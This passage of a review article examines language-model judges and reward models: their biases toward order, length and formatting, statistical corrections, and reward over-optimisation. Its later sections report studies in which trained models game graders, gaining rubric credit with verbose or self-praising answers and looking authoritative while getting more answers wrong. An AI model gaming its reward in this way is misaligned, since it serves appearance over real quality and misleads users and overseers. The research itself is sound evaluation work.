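By 2025, nearly half of the text-generation papers that Yang and colleagues surveyed used a language-model judge. Most tests of these judges use fixed answers that nobody adjusted to raise the judge's score, so these tests are less demanding than training a system on that score.

### Prompts and verdicts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three kinds of prompt for a language-model judge. With a pairwise prompt, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. With a single-answer prompt, it gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. A reference-guided prompt adds a correct solution. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, since 60 systems form 1,770 pairs for every question. Single scores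 avoid this, but they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

Many prompts also include a rubric, which lists the criteria or describes what each score means. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used a typical pairwise prompt. It tells the model to be impartial, to consider six criteria, including accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length. It also asks for a short explanation, followed by a code for the model's choice. One of the questions was "How far are you from Paris?" The first answer explained that an AI has no physical location, and the second expressed uncertainty about the distance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the first because the second implied that the assistant has a location, even though the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred the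 second.

ROUGE and BERTScore apply the same calculation to any two texts. A language-model judge instead generates its verdict from the prompt and what it learned in training, so it can treat the "no" in "no fracture" as more important than the "the" before "scan". It can also accept "imaging found that the left wrist is not broken", which BLEU scores at zero. But nothing in the procedure makes the model check the facts. Accuracy is one of six criteria in the prompt above, and a long, confident answer can seem to satisfy the other five. The judge's explanation doesn't guarantee that it checked the facts either. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) cites several studies in which language models gave plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

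### Early tests of order, length and polish

Zheng and colleagues tested language-model judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% when one was much better, so easy pairs raised the average.

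The 85% looks less impressive as a kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench. They agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the untied pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues put the gap down to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If two raters guessing at random would agree half the time, 85% agreement gives:

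kappa = (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.70

The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas appear to include.

Two smaller experiments in the MT-Bench paper showed that judges responded to form. In one, GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, and the judges compared the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and Claude v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. In the other experiment, GPT-4 lengthened 23 answers that contained a numbered list by adding a reworded copy of the list in front of it. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the longer version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 9%.

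*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test built to separate correctness from polish. In each of its 419 pairs, only one answer follows the instruction, and in 319 "adversarial" pairs the wrong answer tends to look better. For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one that called for a different answer. They paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a better-written answer to the other one, kept the pairs that ChatGPT usually got wrong, and checked them by hand.

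With a plain prompt, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 73% of the adversarial pairs, while two experts agreed with each other on 95%. At best, judges built on ChatGPT or Llama 2 did slightly better than guessing. ChatGPT's result partly reflects how the researchers selected the pairs. A reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each answer a single score, did worse still, picking the right answer in 38% of the pairs.

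In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues found that judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and that judges gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy. Other researchers have obtained high scores from judges for answers with no relevant content.

### Order, length and tone in newer judges

Lukassen and colleagues repeated many of these tests in October 2026 with five current judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison. Because a judge may change its verdict when it simply gets the same prompt again, they subtracted those changes:

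excess = share of verdicts that change after an edit − share that change on a plain repeat

When the two answers swapped places, the excess was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o, and between 1 and 6 for the current judges. Order effects have therefore almost disappeared from leading models, but not from all the judges people use. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position was 12.5 points away from the expected 50%, and Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Both gave almost the same verdicts when the test was repeated, so a judge can be very consistent and still be biased by position.

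Order effects were also common in typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all were sensitive to order, with an excess of 8 to 24 points. The models remain attractive because a typical language-model judge costs 37 times as much. A user can remove the order effect by running both orders and averaging the probabilities.

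The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues compared the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with each judge's verdict, and found a correlation of at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. They concluded that length had become a minor concern, though they tested only one prompt and switched off the models' optional reasoning. Such a low correlation would be surprising even for an ideal judge, since longer answers are often better. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) analysed the original MT-Bench verdicts and found that length correlated strongly with winning, whether the judge was GPT-4 or a person.

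Constructed pairs of answers can separate the effect of length from that of quality, which a correlation can't do. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on 50 answers, each paired with a longer version that added elaboration but no new facts. The score below is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. The last column is the share for answers formatted in markdown, with headings and lists, minus the share for the same content in plain prose.

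| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. Because formatting might also help readers, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the formatted pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though two people are too few for a precise estimate.

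Lukassen and colleagues added padding, an invented citation or an emotional tone to either the better or the worse answer. The table shows how often the judges still chose the better one.

| Edit | Judge | No edit | Worse answer edited | Better answer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| Padding | Current judges (median) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
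| Invented citation | Current judges (median) | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| Emotional tone | Current judges (median) | 97% | 99% | 30% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding and citations, whereas the current judges penalise them. Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, so they would make a current judge look unbiased even though it is biased against padding.

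The results, including the fall from 97% to 30%, show that presentation can decide a verdict between two acceptable answers. They are not evidence that the judges accepted falsehoods, because in the tests of padding and tone both answers were supposed to be correct, and the "better" one was merely clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite of a maths solution begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and many people would also prefer the calmer answer. The rewrites may also have made the solutions less clear, and nobody collected human ratings of them. A judge may also be right to distrust an invented citation. The finding is therefore weaker than LLMBar's, in which judges chose polished answers over correct ones.

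### Correcting scores for length and style

Researchers can also leave the judge as it is and adjust its scores afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and question x:

P(m beats b on x) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δₓ ÷ s) + ψ × dₓ)

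The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. θ is the general difference in quality between the models. Δₓ is how much longer m's answer is, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function levels off, so that an extremely long answer counts little more than a very long one. The last term allows for the difficulty of the question, dₓ, which may affect the two models differently. The corrected score removes the length term:

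length-controlled win rate = average over all questions of σ(θ + ψ × dₓ)

Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the difficulty term is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. (In practice, the lengths must vary for the regression to estimate φ.) The uncorrected win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 69%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be brief or wordy, its win rate against its normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98. Visitors may also favour long answers, so the improvement suggests GPT-4 favoured them more than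 people did.

Chatbot Arena's organisers introduced a similar correction later that year. Their ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ)

To control for style, they added four covariates, which are measured features that might influence the vote:

P(i beats j) = σ(βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

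Here z₁ is the relative difference in the answers' lengths, (lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ) ÷ (lengthᵢ + lengthⱼ), rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The other three do the same for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Fitting the model estimates the strengths β and the style effects γ together, but the ranking uses only the strengths. The effect of length was about 0.25, and the other three were about 0.03 or less. If two systems are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation of z₁ would win σ(0.25), or 56%, of the votes. These were human votes, but the same calculation works for a judge's verdicts.

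Both corrections can remove real quality along with the bias. The regression estimates the effect of length from cases in which a system's answer was longer or shorter than usual. If its longer answers were also more complete, the length term includes the benefit of completeness, and removing the term removes that benefit too. Soumik's experiment included 25 pairs that would cause this problem, each made up of a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. The judges rightly chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, but a regression on those verdicts would find a large effect of length.

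The remaining gap in AlpacaEval is ambiguous for the same reason. The brief answers still had a win rate of only 41.9% after the correction, either because the correction was incomplete or because the answers left out something useful. Constructed pairs are better evidence of bias because they are designed to have the same content, but they don't show how to adjust a ranking of real answers. A correction also has to match the judge. For a judge that penalises long answers, the fitted φ could be negative, and removing the length term would then raise the scores of wordy systems. Neither correction accounts for whether an answer is true.

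### References, reasoning, rubrics and tools

Other defences change what the judge does before it gives a verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested two of them on ten maths questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it still often copied a mistake from one of the answers. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first wrote a solution without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, since a wrong reference could lead it to reject a correct answer.

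On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, Zeng and colleagues got a smaller gain from references than from plain instructions about what to prioritise:

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% |
| Rules, such as putting the instruction first | 80.8% |
| Rules and reasoning before the verdict | 76.6% |
| Rules and GPT-4's own answer as a reference | 82.6% |
| Rules, reference and criteria written for each question | 82.8% |

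Reasoning lowered the result because the written arguments often favoured the more polished answer. Newer models use reasoning better. Soumik tested 200 LLMBar pairs with a prompt that required step-by-step analysis, a rubric with five criteria, and a rule that recorded a tie if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Rubric | Both orders |
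|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 83.0% | 82.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 87.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 70.5% | 58.5% | 60.0% |

Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's score by 13 points and lowered no judge's score. The rubric made little difference for most judges and lowered Llama's score. Showing judges each pair of answers in both orders lowered every score, because LLMBar has no ties and any tie a judge gave counted as a mistake. Soumik then combined all three methods on MT-Bench, where people can call ties. Agreement with people, counting ties, rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Step-by-step analysis also reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68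 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the preference remained strong.

A more elaborate kind of rubric splits a criterion into yes-or-no questions. Nguyen and Ghose applied such checklists to the *SummEval* summaries with four judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained a small statistical model on human ratings to turn the answers into a score. Average agreement between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a program that gave every summary the same score would get 1. But the predicted scores were also closer to human ratings than those from ordinary prompts on all four qualities tested. Without the statistical model, when the score was the share of "yes" answers, the checklist was less accurate than an ordinary prompt at judging coherence.

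*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also fitted weights to human feedback. Its program writes new criteria for a task, adds suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and weights them all by regression. With Qwen3 32B as the judge, Kendall's τ with people's ratings of product descriptions was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary prompt. With GPT-4o-mini judging travel plans, τ was −0.03, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary prompt, although that result varied widely between runs. Existing metrics were sometimes better than a judge with an ordinary prompt. The best of them reached 0.14 in predicting which code suggestions programmers would accept, while GPT-4o-mini reached 0.07 and Qwen3 0.03.

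None of these methods gives the judge facts it doesn't already have, but a judge with a search engine can look them up. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SAFE, in which a language model checks a long answer claim by claim with Google searches. SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When the researchers examined 100 of the disagreements, they found SAFE right in 76. Checking claims one by one can't reveal an important fact the answer omits, but it makes the score depend on evidence outside the text.

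### Errors of meaning that judges detect

The strongest evidence that judges can tell correct answers from incorrect ones comes from JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in 2024. Norman and colleagues used 350 of its answer pairs, on difficult questions in subjects such as maths and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is not. GPT-4o wrote both, so judges can get little help from differences in polish. The table compares five judges' results on these pairs with how often they agreed with people on MT-Bench.

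| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct choices on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The five judges score within 2 points of one another on MT-Bench but differ by up to 30 points on JudgeBench. Agreement with people's preferences is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. The best results may be slightly inflated. Gemini's kappa of 0.84 corresponds to about 92% on a two-way choice, so its reported percentage may leave out some ties, and JudgeBench has been public long enough for newer models to have been trained on it. Even so, 92% is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

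BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore would need a reference solution for this test and would barely penalise a copy of that solution with one wrong number, whereas a language-model judge can do the arithmetic and reject the copy.

Judges can also notice bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Lukassen and colleagues used 500 maths and science solutions whose reasoning GPT-4-Turbo had scrambled without changing the final answer. The current judges switched to the other, sound solution in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But some of the scrambled solutions were absurd, including one that works out the price of a pen using unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. The result is therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch one wrong step in an otherwise sensible argument.

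Pairwise tests also make errors easier to find, because the judge can look where the two answers disagree. Small faults in a single text are harder to find, as the judges' segment-level scores at WMT25 suggested. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three small open models, which all ranked translations of the same passage clearly less accurately than neural metrics did.

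## Models trained against model graders

Developers now train chatbots on the scores of reward models and language-model judges. ROUGE and BLEURT failed when used as training targets, and faults in the current graders can affect the text that people read.

### Fitting and using a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of texts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then took a language model that already wrote summaries and added a component that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. If people preferred summary y⁺ to summary y⁻, the loss for that pair is:

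loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

As in Chatbot Arena's ranking, σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the first text wins. If the preferred summary scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The loss depends on which summary people chose, not on why they chose it. If they usually chose the longer one, the network can reduce its loss by giving longer summaries higher scores.

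The finished reward model then scores the output of a second model, and reinforcement learning adjusts that model to score higher. A penalty keeps it near its starting point:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives to summary y, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β sets the penalty's strength. If β is 0.05 and training has made a summary 20 times as probable, the penalty is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15. The average of this logarithm over the model's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model. The penalty preserves some variety in the output. It also discourages texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, because the scores for such texts are the least reliable.

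### Summaries trained on human preferences

Training on the reward model improved the summaries. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the references.

Unlike ROUGE, the reward model also responded to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger of two reward models scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it also scored a post's title written twice higher than the same title written once in 42% of cases.

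Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE and reward models as optimization targets by generating up to 2,048 summaries of each post and keeping the one that scored highest on one measure or the other. As the number of summaries grew, human preference for the summaries ROUGE chose peaked sooner and at a much lower level than for those the reward models chose.

In another test, the researchers trained against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. For a post whose reference summary describes a landlord who has not repaired a fridge, the overtrained model's summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with "pls halp". Nearly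 the same phrases appear in its summaries of unrelated posts, much like the hotel review that BLEURT rewarded. The grader gave high scores to a kind of text that its training data had not covered. It was not favoring good form over meaning in this case, since the summaries were badly written but still conveyed the rough gist.

### How quality declines as training continues

Because collecting human ratings at every stage of training is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood in for true quality.

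The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results for choosing the best of n answers and for reinforcement learning:

best of n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The larger β is, the sooner the gain wears off. The first curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where the gold score is 1. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so reaching this peak means choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 22,000 would raise d to 3 and lower the gold score to 0.75, even though the chosen answers would have higher proxy scores.

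Gao and colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting point, so it worked like stopping training early.

The proxies' errors must have become more important among high-scoring answers, because quality declined. If a score were just true quality plus an unrelated error, choosing answers by that score would never lower quality on average.

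*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to measure the benefit of more data. The highest gain they could reach scaled with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a model on the reward, so the result may not fully apply to training.

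*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing against an inaccurate grader does not always make answers worse. A grader that scores every answer 10 points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing answers by its scores does no harm.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), refitting a reward model to new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also cites work on graders that reason before they give a score. On validation tasks, these graders beat ones that score immediately, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when they were used for training. A grader's accuracy on fixed answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a reward.

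### How much of the gain was length

Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length explained about a third of their largest model's advantage over one trained by imitation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect in two of three settings. They grouped answers from before and after training into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the gain came from a shift to longer answers.

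They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

L is a target length, such as 156 tokens. The table shows how often language models, used in place of human raters, preferred the trained model's answers to its answers from before training.

| Training data | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
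|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The learned reward did barely better than the length formula. The simulated raters may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers sampled before this training averaged 141 tokens and had a win rate of 48%, whereas answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

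None of the several remedies tried, including a length penalty and a training set balanced by length, worked in all three settings. The 2024 study of direct training methods found that correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and might have made it worse. These experiments used small models and older reward models, so their percentages don't describe current systems. Long answers remain a problem in newer work, but they seem to be more a symptom there than the cause.

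### Rewards from rubrics

In much recent work, a language-model judge checks each answer against a rubric written for that particular prompt. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is:

reward = Σ wₖ × sₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

This makes the score easier to inspect, because a developer can see which criteria an answer met. Training on it can also bring real gains. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on science rubrics raised its score from 41.1 to 44.7 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Training on writing rubrics raised its score on a writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6.

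The medical results were worse. Coverage, the score on criteria of the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Accuracy on medical exam questions also fell, from 65.2 to 62.6. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

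Part of the explanation is that the reward adds up points for separate criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, one of which is advice to send the patient to hospital. An answer that includes this advice and meets four other criteria scores 0.5, while one that omits it but meets eight others scores 0.8. The researchers saw this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

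Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria counted toward the score helped more. The researchers sorted the criteria into a few groups, gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria, and added a condition that would fail the group, such as delaying urgent care. Appropriateness rose to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model still had the best appropriateness score, partly because it gave cautious answers that met few of the other criteria.

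Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within the rubric. As the total score rose, scores on some groups of criteria fell.

### Faults in the judge and faults in the rubric

A higher rubric score can be misleading because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

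To measure errors by the training judge, the researchers looked at criteria that it had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = new credits that all three stronger judges reject ÷ all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The two most common errors both gave answers credit for resembling correct ones. The more frequent was giving full credit when an answer met only one part of a criterion, and the other was accepting an answer on the right general topic that did not make the required claim.

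Training with a better judge did not solve the second problem. After the medical model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three stronger judges preferred its answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

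Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics is a likely cause. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. A rubric can easily list the facts a good answer needs, but not every false statement it might make. Recall scores such as ROUGE have the same weakness. As training continued, the answers contained more claims and more of them were wrong. The researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would remove the errors, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

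### How reliable the measured gaps are

Most of these studies measure quality with another language model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. This cannot expose faults common to both judges, a limit that also applies when one translation metric checks another.

The choice of second judge can also change the conclusion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models, neither of which saw a rubric, compare answers from before and after training. The table shows how often each model preferred the earlier answers.

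| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the medical answers worse after training and the writing better. On science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other nearly always preferred the original, so a study using either judge alone would have reported a clear result that the other contradicts.

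Deliberately adding a known fault to a judge gives firmer evidence about cause. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined score and separately tracked the score without the bonus. In six of eight runs, the combined score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the model did not find the bonus, perhaps because the rewarded feature was rare in that kind of answer.

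On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. Training on instruction-following tasks with the same bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, that model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the same features that the bonus had encouraged.

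An answer key is the most direct way to check whether a model's answers have improved or only look better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning with an imperfect reward. After training, 141 of its answers to 320 test questions went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how authoritative they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

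Changing a model's prompt can also exploit a score, without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi in which an automatic prompt change raised the score for a model's explanations of defects from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the expected wording but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

### BLEU as a reward for chatbots

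BLEU can also train a useful chatbot, which is surprising given the failures of string metrics as rewards. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, began by testing how well BLEU predicts people's preferences between pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. They scored both answers against references written by strong language models and chose the one with the higher BLEU score.

| Method | Agreement with people |
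|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references by various models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

A reward model with 27 billion parameters did only slightly better than the smaller one. The researchers then trained three models on 5,000 prompts each, with either BLEU or the smaller reward model as the reward. They compared the results with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate the references directly. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks graded by a language-model judge.

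| Model | Before training | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. They agreed only moderately, but their ratings show no sign of the broken sentences that ROUGE training produced in 2017. On an automatic test of whether individual claims were true, the BLEU-trained model beat the other two on two sets of questions, and on a third it tied with the model trained on the reward model.

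This is consistent with the evidence that BLEU overlooks errors of meaning, which is clearest when a text is nearly identical to its reference. A chatbot's answer usually shares much less wording with its reference. In one example, two answers about the world's population in 2000 scored 0.18 and 0.10. The better answer, which scored 0.18, had the correct figure of 6.1 billion and the headings the user's request called for, both of which matched the reference. When answers differ this much from the reference, more overlap often means more correct content. If the model came close to copying its references, BLEU would again have trouble distinguishing a correct answer from one with a reversed fact.

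Much of the judgment that BLEU lacks also comes from the references, which are good answers already written by a person or a stronger model. When a weak model writes them, BLEU agrees with people less than the length rule does. Each prompt has its own reference, so a single stock answer cannot score well on every prompt, and padding lowers precision. The models were fluent from the start and trained for only one pass through the prompts, so the experiment does not show what longer optimisation would do. BLEU agreed poorly with people on maths, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

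The result shows that rewarding n-gram matches does not inevitably ruin a model's writing, as the older experiments had seemed to suggest. The failures of 2017 and 2019 must therefore have depended partly on the models, references and training methods of the time. Those experiments also seemed to favor scorers that represent meaning, but such a scorer is not always a much better reward. The reward model predicted preferences only slightly better than BLEU, and training on it produced less accurate claims than training on BLEU in two of three tests. Chang and colleagues did not compare BLEU with the newest judges, so their results do not show that it can match them.

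### Rewards from checkable answers

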